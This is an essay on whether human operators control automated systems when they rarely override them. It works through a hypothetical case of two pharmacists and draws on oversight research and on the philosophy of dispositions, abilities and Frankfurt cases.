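# Human Control When Overrides Are Rarely Used

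## Holding control without using it

Human control over an automated system is a person's ability to direct, stop or correct it. Pilots have it over an autopilot, plant operators over an industrial process, and caseworkers over software that sorts benefit claims. In many of these jobs the person almost never steps in, so it is unclear whether they control the system or are only present. Legislators have still relied on the idea of human control. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring a human who is able to override a high-risk system, not just one who is present.

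Two hypothetical pharmacists, Ruth and Martin, work in different hospitals that use the same dispensing software. In each hospital, the software checks about 10,000 medication orders a month and releases them to the wards, roughly one a minute during the working day. Ruth and Martin each watch the orders on a screen and can press a button to hold one back, but neither has ever done so. If the software had released a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner, Ruth would have noticed the mistake and held the order, but Martin would have missed it. As far as anyone knows, no such order has come up yet, so their logs are identical, with 10,000 orders a month and no holds.

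The two are fictional, and the example simply stipulates what each of them would have done. No auditor could read that off the logs.

An *override* is an act by which a human stops, changes or replaces what an automated system does or recommends. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a driver whose car is parking itself. She can pause it while a group of preschoolers goes past, take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree, or have it change direction further from the tree this time only. All of these are overrides, so the term covers more than emergency stops. The *override rate* is the share of a system's decisions that a human overrides. For Ruth and Martin it is zero, whereas twenty held orders in 10,000 would make it 0.2 per cent.

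*Exercised control* is control shown in actual interventions, and neither pharmacist has intervened. *Dispositional control* means that the operator would intervene successfully if needed. In roughly the same sense, a glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. Ruth has dispositional control over her software and Martin lacks it.

Writers on AI supervision mostly define control dispositionally, as a capacity to act, often without remarking on it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) borrows a definition from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an "effective capacity" to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still alter the outcome, and adds that someone must answer for failing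 to use it. Slides from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, include "having the ability to intervene if necessary" in human oversight. Under any of these definitions, a person could have control for a whole career without ever overriding the system.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

An override rate of zero means different things depending on the overseer's job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for the use of AI in software security, distinguishes several arrangements that people often lump together as "human oversight". Engineers say a human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action before the machine carries it out. The human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself within limits fixed in advance, while a person watches, can veto or halt it in real time, and checks a sample afterwards. Ruth and Martin are roughly in this position.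 Under full autonomy, with the human *out of the loop*, people only set limits beforehand, and they hear about the machine's actions later or not at all. According to the framework, most disputes about human oversight are really about whether the term means approval or monitoring.

If the pharmacists had to approve every order, a zero override rate would reflect 10,000 recorded approvals each month. That looks like better evidence than silence, though perhaps not by much. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may add only the appearance of oversight to an essentially automatic process. Under monitoring, a zero rate means only that the pharmacists did not intervene, and the log doesn't show whether Martin examined an order and let it pass or was on the telephone when it crossed his screen. Under preset limits, nobody can override, so the rate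 is zero by design.

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid argues that people who lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system can still control it through the decision to let it run. Sometimes the designers can automate the intervention. Stock exchanges, for instance, automatically suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a defined range. Other systems cannot simply switch off and must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid considers this kind of control less direct and more demanding, because people have to establish all their confidence in the system before they start it.

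### Why an override rate can be zero

An operator may never override the software because it made no mistakes. The operator's employer will naturally prefer this explanation, and it is sometimes right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This test works only if someone other than the operator has measured the errors. It is also slightly too broad, because some errors don't warrant an override. A pharmacist whose job is to hold dangerous orders, for example, may properly ignore a misspelt ward name. Where nobody has measured the error rate, 10,000 decisions without a known error put some statistical limit on how common errors can be, but only if someone would have noticed them.

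An operator who never overrides a system may not have noticed its errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. They point out that when a system is very reliable, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the operator may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Reliability therefore makes it more likely that no override was needed, but also that the operator missed a needed one through carelessness.

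An operator may also notice an error and be unable to do anything about it. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, summarises a case in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, inadequate training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from intervening effectively. A lack of time alone can have the same effect. If Martin's button works only for the half second before the drug leaves the cabinet, he may see the overdose and still press too late.

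Some operators could override a system but do not dare to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the conditions of oversight that overseers know they may override, and that doing so will not hurt their career where the employer measures throughput. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, states that employers must be willing to accept the downsides of an override. Even a minor deterrent can be enough. Sterz and colleagues mention people who have to file a report after each override and who let an output stand because they doubt they could justify intervening.

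The remaining explanation is that the system may already fit what the operator would accept. Suppose that Ruth, while the hospitals were still testing the software, told its developers which doses she would refuse to release, and they built her limits in. The software then applies her judgment to every order, so she has none to hold. Herrmann distinguishes interventions, which change a system's behaviour temporarily, from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently; only interventions count towards the override rate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which people recalibrate, redesign or retrain a system to prevent future harm. Both hospitals run the same software, so Ruth's limits may also be a major reason Martin's log is clean.

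These explanations can all be true at once. One month's log could contain thousands of correct orders, a few wrong ones that nobody noticed, and one that the pharmacist noticed but let through because the ward was waiting.

### What a successful intervention needs

*Override capacity* is everything that a successful intervention needs: noticing the problem, judging it correctly, being willing and authorised to act, acting in time, and having a mechanism that works. Sterz and colleagues give the fullest analysis of it. They take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and they can perform that action, know that the risk is imminent and what to do about it, and want to avert it. From this, Sterz and colleagues derive four requirements that are together necessary and sufficient for an overseer to be effective.

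*Causal power* is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world, which for the pharmacists means the dose that reaches the patient. Ruth's button locks the dispensing cabinet. If Martin's button only attaches a note to the order and the cabinet opens anyway, he has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a means of influence that makes no real difference. In their view, an unattractive option can still be a real one, such as halting an entire production line for no reason.

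*Epistemic access* means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which need not be perfect. Ruth sees the dose and the patient's weight, and knows what a tenfold error looks like and what a hold will do. Martin sees only the drug's name and a green tick. The tick is a particular problem because it comes from the software he is supposed to be checking. In the University of York piece, McDermid advises that an overseer's knowledge should come from sources independent of the system, since otherwise the human may just click "OK" like an automaton.

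*Self-control* means that a person can decide on any course of action open to them and then follow through. Exhaustion, drugs and boredom can all remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind must wander. On their preferred reading, a split-second lunge for a stop button still counts as self-controlled. Suppose Ruth watches the screen for an hour at a time and Martin for eight. By mid-afternoon Martin may be unable to attend to one order a minute however hard he tries, and whoever wrote the rota is then at fault.

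To have *fitting intentions*, the overseer must want to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Martin lacks them if he recognises the overdose but lets it through to avoid the paperwork. People who override often can also fail this requirement. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and rejects highly ranked applicants of colour. His oversight is worthless even though he exercises plenty of control.

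Intentions depend partly on the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three people, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Workshops with twelve people cannot establish much about pharmacists, but the participants became frustrated within a single session, and Martin has had months for the same frustration to develop.

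Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, Martin is responsible for not stopping the overdose if he lets it through to avoid paperwork, but not if his button does nothing. None of the four definitions mentions having intervened before. The definitions are also deliberately vague, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. An inspector who accepted the whole account would therefore know what to look for in Martin's dispensary, but not how much of it is enough to pass.

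Gaube and colleagues turn the requirements into a practical checklist. Monitoring succeeds when the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention has two preconditions. The first, *oversight capability*, is that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, understands the situation correctly, and coordinates with anyone who shares the task. The second, *intervention feasibility*, depends on whether an action is available, whether it addresses the risk at hand, and how much effort, money, delay or new danger it would involve.

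A person's capability and the feasibility of an intervention can vary independently. If no doctor is on call at three in the morning to rewrite the order, Ruth can hold the overdose only by leaving the patient with no blood thinner. She is as capable as she was at noon, but intervening is much less feasible. In Martin's hospital, a hold might be easy and safe at any hour, but a trainee covering his desk may not have permission to place one. The distinction also applies to the operator who "did not dare". Reluctance may come from the person, in which case training might help, or from the consequences the organisation has attached to intervening, in which case it probably won't.

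Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In a month without errors, neither pharmacist has prevented any harm. Ruth still makes harm less likely than Martin does, but only because of how she would have handled a wrong order if one had come.

### The safety officer and the sceptic

A fire officer at a well-run chemical plant may retire without ever having ordered an evacuation and still have been in charge of safety throughout. Herrmann argues that systems should likewise be designed so that users intervene only in exceptional cases, and that a system needing routine intervention would be better replaced or reconfigured. He adds that permanent suspicion creates extra work and worsens the joint performance of people and machine. On this view, good engineering produces a very low override rate, and an employer who set Ruth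 a monthly quota of holds would only get needless ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) agrees to the extent that it does not accept a high correction rate as proof of good oversight.

The sceptic replies that a power nobody has ever used may not exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that no one has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they would rather read an honest admission that an organisation has not yet stopped anything than a description of its process. The worry applies even when no one is being dishonest, since Martin and his manager may both sincerely believe that he would catch an overdose. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* raises the same doubt about complaints procedures, because few complaints may mean that people do not know the procedure or fear the consequences of using it.

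Rosenbacke and colleagues take the sceptical position, but they accept an independently observed test in place of real use, and they don't treat the number of stops as a score. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary. Ruth's talk with the developers would presumably count.

Martin's employer could repeat the case for the safety officer word for word. Because Martin's and Ruth's logs are the same, a sceptic who rejects that case from Martin's employer must also reject it from Ruth's. The sceptic must then say that Ruth's control is merely claimed, although in the example she does have control.

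## What it means that an operator would intervene

Unlike Martin, Ruth would hold the order if the software released a tenfold overdose. Philosophers call this kind of sentence a counterfactual conditional, and many once thought that having a disposition just meant that some such conditional was true. On this view, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the *simple conditional analysis*: something x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it were to undergo s at t. If x is the operator, s the system's error and r the override, then "the operator is disposed to stop the system if it errs" means that the operator would stop the system if it erred now.

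If the analysis were right, an employer who knew that Ruth had the disposition would also know that she would stop the overdose. Lewis thinks the analysis is false and credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting it. The counterexamples include things that have the disposition but would not give the response, and things that would give the response without having the disposition.

### A capacity that fails when it is needed

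C. B. Martin's main example is the electro-fink, a device connected to an electrical wire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls a wire live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink's wire is dead, but the device senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it is not live now. On its *reverse cycle*, the device is connected to a live wire and makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire would not conduct even though it is live. A disposition is *finkish* if it would disappear in the circumstances that would trigger it.

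One might object that the timing cannot work. If the disposition outlasts the arrival of the stimulus, it should have time to manifest, and if it vanishes at the same instant, the example relies on instantaneous causation. Lewis replies that many dispositions take time to manifest. Electrocution requires a certain power for a certain duration, so an ordinary fast circuit-breaker can stop it partway through. An override also takes time, because Ruth has to see the order, recognise the dose, decide and press the button, and then the cabinet has to receive the signal.

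Suppose Ruth's button reaches the cabinet through the same server that runs the dispensing software. On an ordinary day, she could use it to hold any order. But the only fault that could produce a tenfold overdose is a server crash that also cuts the link to the cabinet within a second or two. Ruth would press the button and the cabinet would open anyway. In some real accidents, the emergency has similarly disabled the means of responding to it.

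A defender of the simple analysis could say that a finkishly fragile glass has a compound disposition, which includes a tendency to stop being fragile when struck, and that calling it fragile describes only part of that disposition. Lewis answers with a sorcerer who is fond of one glass, an exact internal copy of the other fragile glasses from the same production line. The sorcerer only watches the glass, resolved to cast a spell that will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would survive a blow, but only because of the sorcerer. Lewis holds that exact internal duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so this glass is fragile like the others.

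A hospital manager could play the sorcerer's part by watching Ruth's screen from his office. If an alarming order appeared, he would call her at once and convince her that the ward had asked for that dose. He has never needed to call. Ruth herself is just like any pharmacist who would hold an overdose, so by Lewis's reasoning she is disposed to hold it, even though the manager's call would lead her to let it through to the patient.

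### Masks, mimics and late competence

A fragile glass packed in protective material will survive a blow but is still fragile. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls the packing a *mask*. Alexander Bird speaks of *antidotes*, and *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes one of his examples, a pile of uranium above critical mass. The pile is disposed to chain-react catastrophically, but when radioactivity increases, a safety mechanism lets in boron rods that absorb the radiation. A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place, whereas a fink would remove it.

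Too many alarms could mask Ruth's disposition to intervene. Suppose a network fault corrupts one dose and also sets off 400 harmless warnings about label printers and stock levels, with the overdose warning somewhere among them. Ruth's knowledge, eyesight and willingness are unchanged. She would hold the order if she saw the overdose warning, but she would not find it in time.

Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. Ruth's capacity may therefore be masked today, in a hospital where nothing has gone wrong yet. A mask can also lower the chance of breakage without eliminating it, say from 100 to 10 per cent. Turyn argues that the wrap is still a mask even if the glass breaks when dropped, since otherwise nobody could know whether something was a mask until after the drop. By the same reasoning, one lucky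 catch during an alarm flood would not show that such floods are harmless.

The right result can also occur when the disposition is missing. In a story that Lewis takes more or less from Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, although it is not fragile. Philosophers call the Hater a *mimic*. Suppose that Martin's cabinet contains an automatic limiter that locks the door at any dose above five times the usual maximum, and that the software records each lock as "held by duty pharmacist". An overdose on Martin's shift would never reach the patient, and Martin would get the credit for stopping it.

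Another of Lewis's characters, Willie, is a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition that protects him is his brother's. Martin and the limiter are related in much the same way.

Whether this matters depends on whether we want the patient to be safe or Martin to be in control. Lewis suggests that a fragile thing has to break by a direct and standard process, whereas a lethal virus may kill by any route. HIV kills by leaving people open to other infections, and we still call it lethal. The patient's safety is like lethality, because it only requires that the overdose never arrives. Martin's control is more like fragility, since the order has to stop because he noticed it and judged it dangerous.

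The electro-fink in its ordinary cycle has a counterpart too. Suppose Martin cannot yet tell a tenfold overdose from a normal dose, but an alarm for a suspicious order opens a page with the safe range, the patient's weight and an instruction to press "hold". He needs twenty seconds to read it, and the cabinet takes a minute to open. Martin would hold the order, although he lacks the ability to recognize the overdose until the alarm sounds. Lewis calls this a finkish lack of a disposition. A hospital might well arrange this on purpose, and the patients would be safe as long as the alarm was reliable.

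### Lewis's repair and what it leaves out

Lewis keeps the conditional but adds a *causal basis*, the property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass this is something about its microstructure. In Ruth it is her knowledge of doses, her trained eye and her willingness to hold an order. His reformed analysis makes that basis part of the definition:

At time t, x has the disposition to respond to s with r exactly when some intrinsic property B, which x has at that moment, passes a test. We imagine that s happens to x at t and that x still has B up to some later time t′. B passes if the stimulus and B would then together form an *x-complete cause* of the response.

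An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. An x-complete cause includes everything that x's intrinsic properties contribute, though it may leave out events elsewhere.

The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, because it would break if something struck it and it kept its structure. It would not in fact keep its structure, but Lewis sees no contradiction in asking what would happen in the more remote case where it did. Ruth likewise counts as disposed to hold the overdose, because she would hold it if the manager's call left her judgment intact. Martin, whom the alarm page would help, does not count, because he would need to have the basis already. The word "complete" excludes cases where he has only part of the basis. If Martin knew the doses but learned from the alarm which key holds an order, his knowledge of doses would be one cause of the hold but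 not all that he must contribute to it, so he is not yet disposed to hold the order.

Masks are still a problem for Lewis's analysis. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and does not break, so the analysis seems to imply that it is not fragile. Ruth likewise keeps her knowledge and her willingness throughout the alarm flood and still doesn't hold the order. Lewis responds by specifying the stimulus more carefully. For instance, a poison is a substance that kills if someone swallows it without the antidote. He suspects that choosing between this kind of description and one that mentions masks is only a matter of "book-keeping".

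The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension in this answer. Lewis relied on duplicates to show that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, but the packed glass also has an unpacked duplicate, which is undoubtedly disposed to break when struck. Turyn adds that no list of exclusions would be complete, because the possible masks are endless. A general phrase such as "under ideal conditions" may be too broad, since even a sheet of paper would break under ideal conditions for breaking.

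Mimics raise a similar difficulty. Suppose Martin's limiter engages only when nobody at the desk has touched the keyboard for a minute. The pharmacist's inactivity would then help cause the lock, and he could be relied on to remain inactive. On a literal reading of the analysis, he therefore has a disposition to stop overdoses. Lewis would have to reply that the response we had in mind was a stop by the normal route, through the pharmacist's attention.

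In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser regards masking as an open problem for Lewis and proposes a repair. He observes that when people call an ordinary glass fragile, they presume that a blow will not also remove its fragility or otherwise prevent it from breaking. His revised analysis asks what would happen if the stimulus had no such side effects.

Lewis and Schlosser both count a disposition as still present by asking what would happen without the interference. That may well be the right way to define fragility, but it is much less help in an emergency, where side effects are most of the problem and the patient depends on what would happen despite them. The server crash that produces the overdose also cuts Ruth's link, and the network fault also fills her screen.

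### When the trouble comes from the operator

In the cases so far, the interference has come from outside Ruth and she has not been to blame. Suppose instead that she would panic at the sight of a real overdose and be unable to think. It isn't obvious whether panic would take away her capacity to intervene or whether she never had that capacity.

Philosophers disagree over whether finks and masks can be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition. Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* recalls Johnston's shy and intuitive chameleon, which is green but senses whenever someone is about to look at it and blushes red. Johnston thinks the chameleon is disposed to look green to observers, although it would lose this disposition whenever it had an observer. Simon Kittle's *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015) reports two more of Clarke's examples. One is a strong man who loses his strength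 whenever he touches something heavy. The other is Clarke himself at eight or nine, who had a clear run to the goal in a game of American football but dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked that ability.

Sungho Choi objects that, by this reasoning, aluminium would be disposed to rust, because it has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust and only its own oxide layer protects it. Healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky, since they have weight and only their ability to fly keeps them up. Choi prefers to say that a thing with such an internal obstacle lacks the disposition. Handfield and Bird make a similar argument about people in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. They deny that someone has a straightforward disposition to follow a rule and other dispositions that mask it, because at least some of the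 interfering dispositions are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent.

Kittle looks for a principle that would separate the football player from the bird. He argues that fully specifying a disposition requires stating the circumstances. A metallurgist who tests metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin may rightly say that a rod is disposed to break when dropped, and at home she may rightly say that the same rod isn't. He also allows some dispositions to be weaker than others. A player might count as disposed to score if he scores in 30 per cent of the relevant situations, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20 per cent, so he can have both dispositions. Ascribing two opposing dispositions in the same circumstances would be absurd if both had to manifest nearly every time.

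If Ruth would freeze in one server crash out of five and act properly in the other four, she has both tendencies, and when she freezes, that tendency masks the other. If she would freeze every time, Choi's description, that she can hold an overdose on a quiet afternoon but not during a crash, fits her better. How long the obstacle lasts also seems to matter. Turyn considers alcohol intoxication a plausible case of an intrinsic interferer, and it would be odd to say that a pharmacist who is drunk for one evening has lost her training. The patient is no safer under either description, but the difference matters to the employer, because a drunk pharmacist should go home and come back tomorrow, whereas one who always freezes needs different training or a different job.

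### The operator or the operator with the equipment

Override capacity includes authority and a working mechanism, and neither is intrinsic to the operator. If Ruth moved to a desk where the button didn't work, she could no longer hold an order, though nothing in her would have changed. Override capacity therefore cannot be a disposition, in Lewis's sense, of Ruth alone. It belongs to Ruth together with her screen, her button, the cabinet and her permissions.

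Lewis's account allows for dispositions of this kind. In his example, he and a coloured disc are disposed so that he would have a sensation of yellow if they came together. Suppose that the meeting would alter him but not the disc. His disposition would then be finkish and the disc's would not, although the disc's would never manifest. In the server crash, Ruth is in the position of the disc, because the crash changes the equipment but not her. She would still be ready to intervene, but there would be nothing for her to act on.

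*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) discusses a similar distinction that Bird draws about his uranium. Considered apart from its surroundings, the uranium is disposed to chain-react even with the rods lowered, but the uranium and lowered rods together are not. Sometimes we care about the whole, as when we ask whether two people together can lift a piano. Patients likewise care about the dispensary as a whole, including its practice of issuing 400 warnings at once. It is misleading to say that this whole has a masked capacity to hold overdoses, and on Choi's view of internal obstacles, it lacks that capacity.

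Looking at the whole system can also hide whether the person contributes anything. Martin's dispensary, including its limiter, stops overdoses very reliably, but Martin plays no part in this. To find out whether a person has control, we have to include enough equipment for their decision to take effect, and then ask whether their noticing and judging would affect the result.

### Able in general and able now

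Writers on free will draw a related distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and ball has the *specific ability* to serve, while an equally good player with no racket and miles from any court has only the *general ability*. Kadri Vihvelin draws the line slightly differently. As Clarke explains her view, a *narrow ability* consists of the necessary skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it, and exact duplicates share all their narrow abilities. A *wide ability* also requires means, opportunity and no outside obstacles. A guitarist loses the wide ability to play if the only guitar is locked away, or if somebody would tackle him as he reached for it.

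Vihvelin and Michael Fara both explain abilities through dispositions. On Fara's account, a person is able to do something in given circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. A disposition can survive a fink or a mask that would keep it from manifesting, so an ability can too. This suits their aim of showing that people could still be able to do things they never do even if earlier events determined all their actions. On this view, Ruth also keeps an ability to hold orders when the link to the cabinet is about to fail, though Vihvelin would add that this ability is only narrow.

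Clarke thinks such accounts miss what matters about being able to act. If something would prevent me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I exercise my capacity to act, even if I have it. In his example, Sam has a loose nerve bundle between his brain and his shoulder, which is connected now but would disconnect if he tried to raise his right arm. Vihvelin's analysis, which borrows its causal basis from Lewis, appears to imply that Sam is able to raise the arm, because he would raise it if he tried and the nerves stayed connected. Clarke calls this result unwelcome. Ruth's link to the cabinet is much like Sam's nerve bundle, except that it runs outside her body.

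A defender can reply that Sam and Ruth lack only the specific ability. Whittle accepts that there are two kinds of ability here. She concludes that a *global* ability, which a person has across a good range of circumstances, can be masked, but an *all-in local* ability, which takes every relevant detail of the situation into account, cannot. Her example is Sally, who has the global ability to sing but lacks the all-in local ability when her aunt is present, because she freezes.

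For an overseer, the local ability is the important one. Suppose Ruth could hold an order in 95 per cent of the situations that might arise in her dispensary, which is enough for a global ability. If the software releases overdoses only in the other 5 per cent, she could not stop any of them.

Accounts that begin with trying also leave out a step that matters for oversight, because an operator has to notice the system's error before she can try to override it. Clarke imagines a clever and agile medieval knight who cannot look around for an iPhone because he has no idea what one is, though it may still be true that he would look for one if he tried. Similarly, an operator who has never heard of a certain kind of fault might easily stop it if she tried, but it would not occur to her to try.

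### From disposition to control

People who defend a rarely used override often reason roughly like this:

1. The operator has the disposition to stop the system if it errs.
2. Whoever has that disposition has control.
3. So the operator has control.

The case of Ruth's interfering manager is a good test of the argument. On Lewis's analysis, Ruth is disposed to withhold the overdose, so the first premise is true. If the second premise is also true, she has control even though the patient receives ten times the proper dose. Anyone who accepts that dispositions can be masked will get the same result from the alarm flood.

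One could accept this and use "control" for a standing quality of the operator, as one can call a glass fragile even if it is always kept in bubble wrap. The argument then succeeds, but a hospital that wanted protection from overdoses still lacks it. Or one could insist that control must protect, in which case the second premise is false. *Dispositional control* was defined as the operator being such that she would intervene successfully, so it requires more than a disposition, and a finkish or masked disposition does not provide it. Whether Ruth could be to blame for passing an overdose that she could not have held anyway is a separate question, made famous by Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments.

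Martin's control depends on his disposition to intervene, not just on whether the overdose would be stopped, because the limiter would stop it without him. The alarm page gives him dispositional control only if it opens, since he would then read it, understand the danger and hold the order himself.

The argument needs the stronger first premise that Ruth, with the screen, button and permissions she has, would notice and hold an overdose in the circumstances where the software would release one. If that is true, she has the kind of control that protects the patient. It is also much harder to know. Her employer can learn a lot about Ruth by watching her work, but he can't learn that way how a server crash would affect the link between her button and the cabinet.

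## Guiding, standing by and failing to intervene

Suppose the server has now crashed. Ruth was reading a magazine, the cabinet opened, and a patient received ten times the proper dose. An inspector discovers that the crash had cut her link to the cabinet, so pressing the button would have changed nothing. Many people would say this clears her of blame for the overdose, though not for reading the magazine. They may be relying on the old principle that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false.

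*Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, by Di Nucci, presents Frankfurt's example with a killing as the act in question. A man called Black wants Jones to kill Smith but would rather not reveal this. Black waits while Jones makes up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against the killing, Black would manipulate his brain so that he decided to kill Smith and did so. Black might know when to act from a twitch that crosses Jones's face before one decision and never before the other. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Black's readiness to intervene made the killing inevitable without helping to bring it about. Philosophers call stories with this structure *Frankfurt cases*.

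Most of the discussion has been about Jones, but it is also worth asking what Black controls, because he is an overseer with a working override that he never uses.

### Three cars

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses cars to distinguish two kinds of control. When he steers an ordinary car to the right, he has *guidance control* insofar as he actually guides the car in a certain way. He also has *regulative control* insofar as he has the power to guide it differently, such as by steering left.

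Now suppose the steering is broken, though the driver doesn't know it. If he tried to go in any other direction, the car would still turn right, along exactly the path it actually takes. He never tries, so he guides the car as he did before. He has guidance control but no regulative control. As Fischer puts it, he controls the car but does not have control *over* it.

A footnote gives the example of a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner turns right by himself, but if he had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have made the car go right. The learner is in the same position as the driver with the broken steering. Fischer concludes that responsibility for an action requires guidance control but not regulative control.

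He only wants to know what the learner controls, so a steering fault could take the instructor's place. The instructor obviously has regulative control, because she could send the car left whenever she liked, but it is less clear whether she is also guiding it while her hands are in her lap.

Frankfurt discusses a similar case in a later paper, which Di Nucci quotes. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. On this view, the instructor also guides the learner's car, as long as she is ready to intervene. Di Nucci suggests in a note that even the idle Black takes part in what Jones does, because he can still correct or stop it. That seems a large role for Black, whom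 Frankfurt introduced as someone who makes no difference.

Frankfurt's "guidance" also differs from Fischer's guidance control. The driver with the broken steering could not correct the car's course, so he guides it in Fischer's sense but not in Frankfurt's. Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's account of guidance undermines Frankfurt's example of Black and Jones. He reasons that if Black took over Jones's brain, the killing would no longer be under Jones's guidance and would not be his act, so it would be wrong to say that Jones was going to kill Smith either way.

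### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Under Fischer's fuller definition, a person has guidance control of an action if it results from a mechanism that is the person's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. A mechanism here is the kind of process that leads to the action, such as deliberation. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (Clarke, 2011) explains that, in the later version Fischer wrote with Mark Ravizza, a mechanism is a person's own largely because the person accepts that others may properly hold them responsible for what results from processes of that type.

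We test for *reasons-responsiveness* by keeping the actual mechanism and the laws of nature fixed, changing the reasons, and asking what the person would do. Fischer distinguishes three degrees of reasons-responsiveness. Suppose an instructor is watching the road and not braking.

- Her mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it operates, she has reason to brake, and she brakes for that reason. She would pass even if the only thing that could make her brake was a marching band.
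- It is *strongly* responsive if, given sufficient reason to brake, she would recognise the reason, choose to brake and do it. Fischer has in mind the situation most like the actual one in which there is such a reason.
- It is *moderately* responsive if she recognises reasons in a minimally coherent pattern and would act on at least one of them. An instructor who saw danger in a child on a red bicycle but none in a child on a blue one would fail.

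Moderate responsiveness therefore requires a good deal of a person's recognition of reasons and very little of her reaction to them. The imbalance is deliberate, because if responsibility required strong responsiveness, weakness of will would excuse an instructor who sees every hazard but is usually too embarrassed to brake.

The rule about the actual mechanism lets Fischer deal with Frankfurt cases. In one of his own, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, deliberates briefly and rescues her. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. Because he never considered it, the guilt was not part of the process that produced the rescue, and the test leaves it out. Matthew's ordinary deliberation could have led him to act differently if he had had different reasons, so he deserves praise for the rescue.

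### Control of what one does not do

An instructor who sits still performs no action that Fischer's definition could apply to, so Fischer also needs an account of omissions. He uses "omission" so broadly that everyone alive is now omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. His account therefore has to distinguish the omissions we control from those we don't.

Some omissions consist only in not moving one's body in a certain way, such as not pressing a pedal. For these, the failure to move has to come from one's own moderately responsive mechanism. Fischer identifies this with whatever mechanism leads to the thing one does instead. Other omissions, such as not stopping the car, also involve something outside the body, and here the account has two stages. Suppose that a person moves in way B, through mechanism M, and some result C follows through a process P. She has guidance control of not preventing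 C if there is another way of moving, B\*, such that:

1. with M and the laws of nature held fixed, there is some scenario in which she has reason to move in way B\* and does so for that reason, and
2. if she moved in way B\*, a process of type P took place, and no new triggering event occurred, the result would be different.

A *triggering event* is one that would start a causal chain leading to C, as a lightning strike starts a fire that burns down a house. The second condition excludes triggering events that did not happen.

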